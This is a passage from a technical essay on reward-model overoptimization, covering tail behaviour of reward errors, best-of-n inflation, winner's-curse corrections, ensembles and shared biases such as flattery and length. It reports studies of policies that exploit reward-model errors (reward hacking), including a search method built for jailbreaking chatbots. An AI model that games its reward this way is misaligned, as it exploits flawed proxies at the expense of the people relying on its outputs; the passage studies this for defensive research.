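To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, Kwa and colleagues examined a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from the chat model Llama 2 7B. The small model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail.

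Random samples of this size contain almost no events rarer than one in 30,000. To look further into the tail, they used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a discrete optimization method developed to find strings that break a chatbot's safeguards. It changes tokens step by step to raise the score. The best sequence it found scored only modestly higher than ordinary text, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1340). A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, as much as best-of-n with n above a million, and would gain about 0.026 in average reward. The theorem, by contrast, describes an enormous gain in reward for very little KL divergence.

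The result is consistent with light tails but cannot establish them. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and stronger methods might find higher scores. It also measured the proxy reward, not the error. Kwa and colleagues think the error is unlikely to be heavy-tailed when the proxy reward is light-tailed, because the gold reward would have to cancel the error's extremes, but they had no gold scores to check this. Two models from 2024 or earlier are also a narrow basis for conclusions about current ones.

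Zhang and colleagues have since found heavier tails by training a policy to search directly for token sequences that a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, overrates. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became clearly heavier than a normal distribution's, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Both findings can be right, because the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy, and these rewards came from a policy trained to exploit the model.

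A harder problem for the third position is that Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, when it should have kept rising if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. In their example, the gold reward is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality, but very high scores come only from mediocre responses, and the expected gold reward returns to zero.

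Dependence between the error and the gold reward can even reverse the effect of the tail, so the tail alone doesn't determine whether optimization helps. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study a case in which large errors are most likely for the worst responses. Optimization then drives the gold reward to its minimum, and faster when the error's overall tail is lighter. If the error and gold reward are instead jointly Gaussian and the gold reward has the larger variance, optimization keeps raising the gold reward whatever their correlation.

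### How far the replies go

Those who count trials can accept the theorems and point to the measurement. If the errors are light-tailed, the number of trials does govern the inflation. For example, once the developer knows that the error is Gaussian, n gives the average largest error and an upper limit on the inflation. This reply holds only as far into the tail as someone has checked. It also covers only how much the reward model overrates the winner, which a developer could predict perfectly without knowing whether the winner is better or worse than an ordinary response.

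The number of trials still matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Best-of-1,000 makes any response at most 1,000 times more likely, so in the Pareto example errors above 1,000 add at most 0.0015 to the average, whereas the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats gained 15 from them. Zhang and colleagues prove that for tails of the form exp(−x^θ), the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ), so its inflation is finite for any given n.

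Mutual information does worse at limiting the bias. Zhang and colleagues describe a selector that takes the highest of n scores with probability c/ln n and otherwise chooses at random. Its mutual information with the scores stays bounded as n grows, but with θ = 1/2 its bias grows at least like ln n. They restore a limit by replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. The second position then holds for these tails, but with a different measure of information.

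A second reply is to clip the scores. A ceiling of 10 would limit the 1% policy's gain in the Pareto example to about 0.1. Any score confined to an interval of length w is also sub-Gaussian with width at most w/2, so the information bound applies to the proxy reward again. But clipping erases real differences above the ceiling. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses if its rewards were clipped.

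A developer could instead replace each score by its rank, the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Ranks lie between 0 and 1, so in training with a KL penalty β, the optimal policy can raise the probability of any response by at most a factor of e^(1/β). Zhang and colleagues did the opposite, making the tail heavy by raising a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while preserving their signs, which left the order of the responses unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed.

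Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. It would therefore have chosen the same responses before and after either change. A rank transform bounds the winner's score but leaves the winner unchanged, even if it is a bad response.

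## Fourth position: measure the inflation instead of counting trials

The corrections described so far all depend on properties of the error that developers can rarely check, such as how quickly it varies between nearby actions or how heavy its tail is. Supporters of the fourth position prefer to measure the inflation. They score the chosen actions again with independent data, use trusted labels to decide how extensively to search, or lower the scores they trust least.

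### Scoring the winner a second time

The simplest way to measure the inflation is sample splitting. A developer divides the human comparisons into two halves, trains a reward model on each, chooses a response with one model and scores it with the other. However many candidates there were, the second model's score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen response's gold reward if that model's errors are independent of the choice and average zero for every response.

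Separate data guarantee the independence but not the zero average. In the earlier Gaussian example, the winner of best-of-100 scores 2.51 s on average, and half of that is error. If half of the error variance is common to both models, perhaps because annotators in both halves prefer long answers, the second model gives the winner 1.88 s on average. The developer sees the score drop by 0.63 s but misses the other half of the inflation. Larger ensembles of reward models also fail to reveal error that all their members share.

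*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that a second model can miss the inflation entirely. In the paper's first example, the outcome rises in a straight line as a treatment t goes from 0 to just below 1, then drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin. If the drop occupies the last 1% of the range, the line's root-mean-square error is only about 6% of the highest outcome. But the line peaks at t = 1, where it predicts 99.5% of the highest outcome and the true outcome is zero. A line fitted to fresh data would be the same, so splitting the sample doesn't reveal the inflation.

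The analyst in this example used the wrong kind of model, whereas the paper's second example uses the right kind but with regularization. People go to city A or city B, and their outcome in either city is b·x, where x is a personal trait. Nearly everyone in the historical data went to city B, so the data barely distinguish an effect of x in both cities from an effect only in city B. Ridge regression, which favours small coefficients, splits the effect evenly between these two explanations. The fitted model therefore predicts that people with negative x would do better in city A. Assigning people accordingly appears to gain 0.2b per person on average, but the real gain is zero. With enough data, the fitted model is accurate on historical cases and nearly identical from one sample to the next, so a second model fitted to another sample predicts the same false gain.

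Published studies rarely correct for any of this. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* and found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, optimized a decision with it and reported the improvement. In 53 of them, a predictive model supplied the outcomes of decisions nobody had tried, and in 35 of those the same model had also chosen the decisions. Only five of the 53 attempted a correction. Twenty-five defended their results by citing the model's accuracy and 19 by citing its stability, but neither property rules out the errors in the two examples.

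They also simulated a program that assigns refugees to 43 locations, for which published papers report employment gains of 22–75%. In the simulation, employment depended on the person and on the place but not on the match between them, so no assignment could raise the overall rate. The standard method still estimated gains of around 60%. The simulation doesn't show that the published gains are false, and one of the teams they criticized has since produced estimates that don't rely on a predictive model.

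Such estimates usually come from inverse probability weighting. This method uses only the people whose historical placement happened to match the one the new policy would have chosen, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. The resulting estimate is unbiased, but with 43 locations it was too noisy to be much use. Developers of language models have a better option, because they can generate the chosen response and ask a person to judge it.

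In *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025) account for the later statistical test while searching for a policy. They rank policies by expected gain and by how many standard errors above zero the weighted estimate of that gain is likely to be. The policy that does best on the test makes only small changes to current practice. Increasing the expected gain beyond that policy's makes the gain harder to verify.

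### Choosing n with trusted labels

A developer with some gold labels can use them to decide how large n should be. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, replace each proxy reward with its rank u among the reference policy's responses, from 0 to 1. Let g(u) be the average gold reward at rank u. Best-of-n picks a response of rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its expected gold reward is

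G(n) = ∫g(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

If we treat n as continuous, G peaks where its derivative is zero:

∫g(u)·(1 + n ln u)·uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

The factor 1 + n ln u is positive only for ranks above e^(−1/n), which at n = 100 means the top 1%. Raising n shifts probability from ranks below that cutoff to ranks above it. Expected true reward peaks when this shift stops increasing it, at a point called the hacking threshold.

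Their condition for a threshold is that gold reward rises with rank among the lowest-scoring responses and falls with rank among the highest-scoring ones. If it rises with rank at both ends, more search always raises gold reward, and if it falls at both ends, any search lowers it. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, gold reward dips before it improves with more search. The peak can also lie below n = 1, in which case even best-of-two is worse than a single draw.

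G can turn more than once for a bounded gold reward, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it turns at most once. Suppose responses are worth 1 if they rank between 0.5 and 0.6 or above 0.99, and 0 otherwise. The average reward from best-of-n is then 0.11 at n = 1, 0.13 at n = 2, 0.09 at n = 7 and 0.63 at n = 100, so G turns twice. Khalaf and colleagues' proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. Their conclusion holds when g(u) itself turns at most once, which seems plausible for many reward models but needs checking.

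Their algorithm, HedgeTune, works as follows.

1. Score a sample of reference responses with both the proxy and the gold reward.
2. Convert the proxy rewards to ranks.
3. Estimate the integral above from the sample for a trial value of n.
4. Adjust n by bisection or Newton's method until the integral is zero, then round to a whole number.

In the counterexample, HedgeTune could settle near n = 2 and miss the much better results at n = 100. Plotting G over the whole range would avoid this without extra labels.

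HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, the weighted draw that Aminian and colleagues studied, by finding the weighting at which gold reward and proxy rank are uncorrelated among the selected responses. A third version of best-of-n draws a random number of samples, equal to one plus a Poisson variable. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, this version comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal policy for training with a KL penalty at the same average proxy reward. A developer could therefore use it to estimate how strongly to optimize with reinforcement learning before training anything.

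In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the gold reward except among the proxy's highest scores, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50. They also trained small proxy models on a larger model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. HedgeTune found the peak when the gold reward rose and then fell, but when the proxy conflicted with the gold reward throughout, the best setting was not to search.

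These experiments used gold scores for 12,600 responses to each of hundreds of prompts, which was practical only because a model supplied the scores. Labels of ordinary responses are also of little use for measuring inflation in a search over many responses, since few of them rank near the top. Weighting 10,000 labels by n·uⁿ⁻¹ gives an effective sample size of about 200 at n = 100 and about 20 at n = 1,000.

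### Limiting how far the search can go

Instead of finding the best n, a developer can change the search so that a large n does no harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from the root-mean-square error ε of the proxy over reference responses. For any policy π, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average size of the error to

ε·√C(π), where C(π) is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y drawn from π.

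They call C the coverage coefficient. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so C rises much more when a policy makes rare responses common. For best-of-n, C is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. At n = 100, the limit on the error is 7.1ε, nearly three times the expected largest error among 100 Gaussian draws. Because this limit requires only a finite ε, it also applies to the Pareto errors for which the KL bound gave no limit.

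Coverage also limits how well any method can do. Let π* be a good policy that the developer wants to match, with coverage coefficient C. Huang and colleagues prove that every selection method can, in the worst case, fall short of π* by at least a quarter of ε√C. Best-of-n may do worse. A larger n makes the sample more likely to contain a response as good as those of π*, but also more likely to contain one that the proxy overrates. Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) instead of ε, which is ten times larger when ε = 0.001, ignoring constants. Tuned best-of-n nearly closes this gap if π* makes no single response vastly more probable than the reference policy does.

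Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, aims to sample from a fixed distribution. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by the weight max(0, (r − c)/β), where r is the proxy reward. The developer picks β, and the algorithm sets the cutoff c so that the weights average 1. It draws N responses to estimate c, then draws new ones and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first response it accepts.

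Suppose proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.55, and the highest-scoring response becomes 4.5 times as likely as under the reference policy. Best-of-n would make it n times as likely. Under pessimism the factor stays at 4.5 however large N becomes, because further samples only bring the output closer to the same distribution. The method's guaranteed minimum performance therefore does not drop as N grows, though results that start above that minimum may still fall toward it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method did not collapse.

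The best β depends on ε and C, which a developer has to estimate or tune with gold labels. The goal is also disputed. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the gold reward may have no meaningful numerical scale when people only compare pairs of responses. They instead judge methods by win rate, the probability that the chosen response beats a fresh one from the reference policy, and measure the proxy's error by how often it misjudges such pairs. Under these definitions, well-tuned best-of-n is optimal, and Huang and colleagues' method can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant whose performance also doesn't decay with n. I find no contradiction between the two papers, both of which Adam Block co-wrote, but they imply that a developer must decide what "overrated" means before choosing a guard against it.

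### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it holds back good unusual responses along with bad ones. Their own method, caution, adjusts each response's score separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the score. The error tends to be larger for unfamiliar responses. This resembles Dearnaley's deduction, except that they tune the multiple instead of deriving it from a count of options.

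They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and up to 512 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best sample size and at 512. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two sets are outside its training data.

| Basis for selection | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
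| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

At 512 samples, the penalty adds nearly ten points on GSM8K. But on the two harder sets, selection works best without the reward model, so the gains there come from avoiding a bad proxy rather than correcting it. Part of the effect may also come from format. In one example, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for error, so a familiar-looking response that the reward model overrates would get no penalty.

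### Shrinking the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy, combining each estimate with a prior, also works when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose gold rewards have a normal prior with mean μ and variance τ², and a response's score x has independent normal error with variance σ². The posterior mean of its gold reward is

μ + (x − μ)·τ²/(τ² + σ²).

In the discussion of Dearnaley's deduction, option A had an estimate of 3.0 with an error width of 1, and option B had an estimate of 2.5 with an error width of 0.5. Under a standard normal prior, A's estimate shrinks to 1.5 and B's to 2.0, so B now has the higher estimate.

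The calculation needs no trials factor. The posterior is already conditioned on all the scores, and the scores determine which option wins, so learning that A came first doesn't change the posterior for A. If the prior and the error distribution are right, the winner's gold reward equals its posterior mean on average, however many options it beat.

The objection is that both are usually wrong. Suppose a developer assumes standard normal errors, but one response in a thousand has an error with a standard deviation of 10. For a score of 8, the developer's posterior mean is 4.0. The correct posterior mean is about 0.08, because a score that high almost certainly comes from one of the rare responses with large errors. The concern about tails in the third position therefore applies fully to the Bayesian correction.

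Analysts can estimate the prior from the data, a method known as empirical Bayes. Berman and colleagues shrink each option's estimate towards the average of all options, by an amount that depends on how far the estimates spread beyond what noise would produce. In simulations based on an online testing platform, this method had the lowest mean squared error of those they compared. They warn that the spread is hard to estimate from few options, and that shrinkage can undervalue an exceptional one. Experimenters can measure their noise from repeated observations, but a reward model's scores show only the combined spread of quality and error, and retraining reveals only the part of the error that changes between copies.

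Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey take another approach, which needs no prior. They estimate the winner's true value as the one that would make its score typical, given that it had to beat the runner-up. If the winner scores 3.0, the runner-up scores 2.5 and the errors are standard normal, the estimate is about 1.9. If the runner-up scores 2.9, the estimate falls to about −3.8, so near-ties make it useless. To prevent this, they limit the estimate to a range that would be valid for all candidates at once. In the version that Berman and colleagues tested, this range comes from the Šidák correction and widens with the number of candidates, so the method again depends on the trial count.

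### Labels, sensitivity and forecasts

Measuring inflation directly can take few labels. In the Gaussian model with half the variance due to error, exact gold scores for 30 winners of best-of-100, each from a different prompt, would give the average inflation with a standard error of 0.1 s. If human ratings add noise with standard deviation s, the same precision would take about 130 winners. Labels of winners apply only to the reward model and the n used to select them. Labels of ordinary reference responses can be used for any n, but matching the precision of the 30 exact scores at n = 100 would take roughly 1,500 of them.

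Sample splitting reduces the need for new labels but makes the choice less reliable. Suppose the true gap between two options is twice the standard error of their measured difference in the full data. By a formula from Berman and colleagues, an analyst picks the worse option 2.3% of the time when choosing with all the data and 7.9% of the time when choosing with half.

A trial count, by contrast, lets the developer forecast the inflation before buying any gold labels. If the error is uncorrelated with quality, its standard deviation cannot exceed that of the proxy, s. Under the Gaussian model, the inflation is then at most s·m(n), or 2.51 s for best-of-100. The count also lets the developer extrapolate from a measured inflation to searches nobody has run. An inflation of 1.25 s at n = 100, for example, implies 1.93 s at n = 10,000. At that n, 10,000 labelled reference responses would be only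 about as informative as two labelled winners. Labelling a few dozen winners at n = 1,000 would be an inexpensive first test of the extrapolation.

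## Does a reward model's error have a null distribution that can be simulated?

A developer can use a trial count to forecast inflation before buying gold labels, but only if they know how the reward model's errors behave. Physicists learn this by simulating searches with no signal. A developer needs an equivalent simulation to count regions for a reward model, or to run the search on scores that contain only error. Rescoring the winners with gold labels requires no simulation, so the case for counting depends on whether such a simulation is possible.

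### What one simulated data set would contain

For a reward model, one simulated data set would be a set of errors, one for every response the search could reach. The developer would have to draw the errors jointly, so that similar responses got similar errors. Adding them to equal gold rewards and running best-of-n would give one draw of the largest error under the null. Using realistic gold rewards instead would give one draw of the winner's error, and averaging that error over many simulations would give the inflation.

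Grosso and colleagues list three ways to generate null data for searches that use machine learning: drawing from a model of the background, shuffling labels, and resampling the observed data. Each method has a counterpart for reward models.

- The developer treats a trained model's scores as the true quality, simulates annotators who choose between responses accordingly, and trains a new model on their choices. The new model's error is its score minus the score that generated the data.
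- The developer replaces the recorded choices with coin tosses, as in the robot-arm example, and retrains.
- The developer resamples the recorded comparisons with replacement and retrains, usually with a new random seed. Differences between the copies then serve as draws of the error.

Coin tosses, simulated annotators and resampled data all miss errors that come from the annotators' habits. If annotators tend to pick the longer answer whatever its quality, coin tosses won't reproduce that tendency. Simulated annotators will, but the original model's scores define the truth in the simulation, so the preference for length counts as quality instead of error. Resampled data contain the tendency every time, so every copy of the model learns it and comparing the copies doesn't reveal it.

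A simulation need not be accurate for every possible response. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified policy that errors barely affect training if they occur only on responses the initial policy is unlikely enough to produce. But the probability threshold for such responses shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the result offers little reassurance about long runs.

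### Retrained copies as draws of the error

Two experiments from 2023 tested how much the differences between copies of a reward model reveal about its error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of a reward model on the same comparisons. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. A 7-billion-parameter model supplied both the labels and the gold reward. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

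The ensembles combined the scores of five reward models by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-n up to n = 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the average still led to overoptimization, but the two more conservative rules did not. In reinforcement learning, those two rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced performance.

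Disagreement between copies therefore tracked much of the harmful error. When the policy trained on the average score with clean labels, the variance between copies nearly tripled, which suggests that the policy was moving towards responses that only some copies overrated. But the design favoured ensembles because the data contained no systematic bias for all five copies to learn, since the labels came from the gold model itself and were flipped only at random.

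Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These reward models had nearly identical accuracy on ordinary held-out data (standard deviation at most 1.2 percentage points). Yet on both tasks with human comparisons, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time.

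Models that shared a pretraining seed gave one another's winners higher scores than models that did not. The amount of error a simulation finds therefore depends on how much of the training the developer repeats. Changing only the fine-tuning seed, as Coste and colleagues did, misses any error the models inherit from pretraining. The ensembles showed the same pattern. In best-of-n summarization with the largest reward models, the average of five models achieved a win rate of 90% against the reference policy when their pretraining seeds differed and 87.3% when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. A single model achieved 85.3%.

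Even the more varied ensembles had errors in common, and policies trained with reinforcement learning exploited them. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members. Only about 8% of the responses in the human comparisons were lists, and the share was similar among preferred and rejected responses. In another task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. The policy probably moved far from the training data, where the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so they disagreed little where their error was large.

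Later work supports this result. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as a developer averages more independently retrained copies of a reward model, the optimal policy's gold reward approaches what it would be if the policy were trained on the copies' expected score. The gap shrinks like one over the square root of the number of copies. If the expected score is biased, the policy approaches the optimum for a biased reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgment of several evaluators at first improved on GSM8K math problems, but with longer training its accuracy fell while the evaluators' reward kept rising.

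### Biases that current reward models share

Newer reward models also share errors. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the top-ranked model on a standard benchmark, and found several biases in all of them.

- **Flattery.** They kept only questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.
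- **Overconfidence.** All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Length.** The oldest model favoured wordy solutions to math problems. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove that preference, penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.
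- **Position.** Scores depended on where the correct answer appeared in a list of options.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) includes the number of paragraphs among five style features that can distort a reward model's scores.

The length bias changes sign between models, so it would partly cancel in an ensemble of old and new ones. Retraining any one of them by its own recipe would presumably reproduce its bias in every copy. Whether an error counts as shared therefore depends on which models are grouped together. One source of shared bias is the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. It also warns that correcting a single bias can redirect the search to others, and that flattery and expressed confidence are the most likely substitutes for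 length.

Some of these biases have little effect on a modest search. Fein and colleagues found that, among samples from the same math problem, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.076 in magnitude. Removing the length signal from the models' internal activations raised best-of-64 accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. But the rise of list-style answers shows that reinforcement learning can make a feature dominant even when it has no visible advantage in the training data.

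### How much inflation the copies reveal

Suppose the gold reward has variance G, the part of the error common to all copies has variance C, and the part that varies between copies has variance U. All three parts are Gaussian and independent. If best-of-n uses the average score of J copies, the standard deviation of that average is S = √(G + C + U/J), and the winner's error splits into

- a common part, C·m(n)/S,
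- a varying part, (U/J)·m(n)/S.

A simulation based on retrained copies of a reward model uses the average of very many copies as the true reward. That average contains both the gold reward and the error shared by all the copies, so the simulation recovers only the part of the error that varies between copies.

The table shows the result for best-of-100 when half the variance of a single copy's score is error. The inflation is in units of s, the standard deviation of that score.

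| Share of error variance common to all copies | One copy: simulated | One copy: actual | Average of five: simulated | Average of five: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 25% | 0.94 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 1.18 |

Averaging an ensemble reduces the actual inflation but makes the simulation less trustworthy. If the copies share half their error variance, the simulation reproduces half the inflation of a single copy, as in the sample-splitting example, but only a sixth of the inflation of a five-copy average. With infinitely many copies, it would predict no inflation, while the actual inflation would be 0.72 s.

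The p-value is distorted even more. In the same case, an error equal to 5 standard deviations of the simulated error is only 3.5 standard deviations of the full error. Its local p-value is therefore 0.0002, about 700 times larger than the one calculated from the simulation.

The developer could not determine which row applies from more copies. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot identify the common error. Adding any function of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In the notation above, disagreement between copies reveals U, but the scores reveal only the sum of G and C.

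An outside measure of quality can separate the two, and Afrin and Shihab used a held-out reward model for this. By their estimate, a panel of four reward models reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, close to the 50% row. At that correlation, no panel of any size would reduce the variance more than 1.8 independent models would. The true correlation may be lower, because noise in the held-out model enters every measured error equally and so cannot be distinguished from shared error. Two outside measures with independent noise would remove this distortion, but independence is hard to guarantee when both are learned models.

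### A warning from brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers had a better-developed theory and still got the null distribution wrong. A typical study compares activity at many thousands of points in the brain and looks for clusters of neighbouring points where the difference exceeds a threshold. To decide how large a cluster must be to count as significant, software packages used either random-field theory, which is related to the Euler characteristic method, or simulations of smooth noise.

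Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson (2016) tested these corrections in *Cluster Failure*. They analysed resting scans of 499 healthy people as if the people had been performing a task. They compared randomly chosen groups, so nearly every significant difference had to be a false positive. They ran about three million group analyses with three popular packages. At least one significant cluster should have appeared in 5% of analyses, but for some settings the rate reached 70%.

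Tests of single points were conservative, and clusters built with a strict initial threshold of p = 0.001 gave much better results than those built with p = 0.01. The theory failed mainly because the packages assumed that spatial correlation fell off like a Gaussian curve. In real scans it had a longer tail, so large clusters of noise were more common than expected. A permutation test, which shuffles the group labels and needs no assumption about the shape of the correlation, had a false positive rate close to 5% when comparing two groups.

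The article first cast doubt on some 40,000 studies, a figure the researchers soon withdrew. Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston replied that the results supported random-field theory at the strict threshold. Robert Cox and colleagues, who develop one of the packages, introduced a correlation function with a longer tail, which brought the package's error rates much closer to 5%. In a 2019 follow-up, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols addressed criticism of their artificial task designs and estimated that at least 10% of brain-imaging studies had used the most problematic method.

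Resting scans exposed the problem because they were real data with no task effect. The closest equivalent for a reward model is a set of equally good responses, such as many correct solutions to the same math problem. If correctness is all that matters, best-of-n selection among these solutions shows how much the actual model's top score is inflated under the null, including inflation from errors that every copy would share. The solutions may still differ in clarity, and the method works only where someone can check the answers. It is still a better null than coin tosses because the scores come from the reward model being tested.

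### Searches that look everywhere at once

Particle physicists face a version of the problem when they use machine learning to search for unexpected signals. They commonly train a classifier to distinguish events in a region of interest from background events. If there is no signal, both samples follow the same distribution and the classifier can learn only chance differences. Physicists then select the events that look least like background and test whether there are more than background alone would produce. If they use the same events for training and counting, the count tends to be too high.

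In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) compare this with dividing the data into bins and reporting only the fullest one. Each setting of a neural network's weights selects a different set of events and so acts like a separate bin, and training searches through these bins without producing a list of them. A classical search fits one shape at one position at a time, whereas a flexible model, as Grosso and colleagues point out, can adapt to fluctuations of any shape, anywhere in the data, during a single training run. The Gross–Vitells extrapolation fails in this setting.

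Physicists can repeat the entire analysis, including training, on many simulated background samples. Grosso and colleagues consider this the best option when it is feasible, because it gives correct p-values while using all the data for both training and testing. They also suggest limiting the model's flexibility. One detector they describe uses a few adjustable bumps, so it cannot respond to more separate fluctuations than it has bumps. Limiting flexibility also makes the model less sensitive to signals finer than it can resolve.

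Sample splitting also gives correct p-values but reduces sensitivity. A compromise called k-folding divides the data into k parts and tests each part with a model trained on the others. Hein and colleagues tried all these approaches on artificial Gaussian data and on simulated collisions. With five folds, some p-values were still too small, because a large fluctuation often appeared in several parts and several models selected it. Using more folds made this worse. Stopping training early fixed the problem for neural networks on the Gaussian data, but not for boosted decision trees, another kind of classifier. In the collision data, early stopping also made the networks less sensitive to real signals.

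Retrained copies can reveal the chance patterns that a reward model picks up in training, just as repeated training does in physics. Copies that share most of their comparisons have the same weakness as overlapping folds, since an odd cluster of comparisons can skew many of them at once. More importantly, physicists have a model of the background that they can constrain with real data, and reward modelers do not. Grosso and colleagues caution that the calibration is only as good as that model. If the real background has a bump that the model lacks, running more simulations won't account for it. Simulations would likewise miss annotators' preference for long answers if the model left it out.

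### Predict the inflation, then buy the labels

An experiment could measure how much of the inflation the retrained copies miss. None of the ensemble studies described here used the copies to predict inflation and then checked the prediction against gold labels.

1. Train about 20 copies on resampled comparisons with new seeds, starting from several pretrained models if possible. Eisenstein and colleagues have released 15 pretrained models that would suit this.
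2. For n = 10, 100 and 1,000, choose winners with one copy and subtract the average score that the other copies give them. Correct for any average difference on ordinary responses, and record the result as the prediction.
3. Ask people to compare the winners with ordinary responses without knowing which is which. A reward model's scores are log-odds of preference, so these choices give an estimate of the gold reward on the same scale.
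4. Calculate the actual inflation and divide the prediction by it.

In the Gaussian model, this ratio equals U/(U + C) for every n. A ratio near 1 would mean that retraining provides a usable null distribution. A steady ratio of 0.5 would also be useful, because the developer could double the simulated inflation for larger searches. If the ratio fell as n grew, shared errors would make up a growing part of the error among the highest scores, and a correction fitted to small searches would fail in large ones. If the human judgments are about as noisy as the ratings considered earlier, about 130 winners for each n would give a standard error of 0.1 s, enough to distinguish an inflation of 1.25 s from 0.63 s.

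The choice of judges matters more than their number. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons would share the copies' biases and make the prediction look more accurate than it is. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a separate language model detected more reward hacking than an evaluator trained on the original preference data. Other learned models are not a safe substitute either, because they can disagree with each other. In Afrin and Shihab's study, the scores of two held-out models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The experiment should therefore start with tasks where a program or an expert can check the answer, and include some prompts where all the candidates are correct, so that any advantage in the winner's score is error.

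## Do measured overoptimization curves follow the trial count?

Several groups have measured the gold rewards of the winners in searches of many sizes. Their measurements show whether inflation grows with the size of the search as a trial count implies, but they don't test a forecast from retrained copies.

### What a pure trial count predicts

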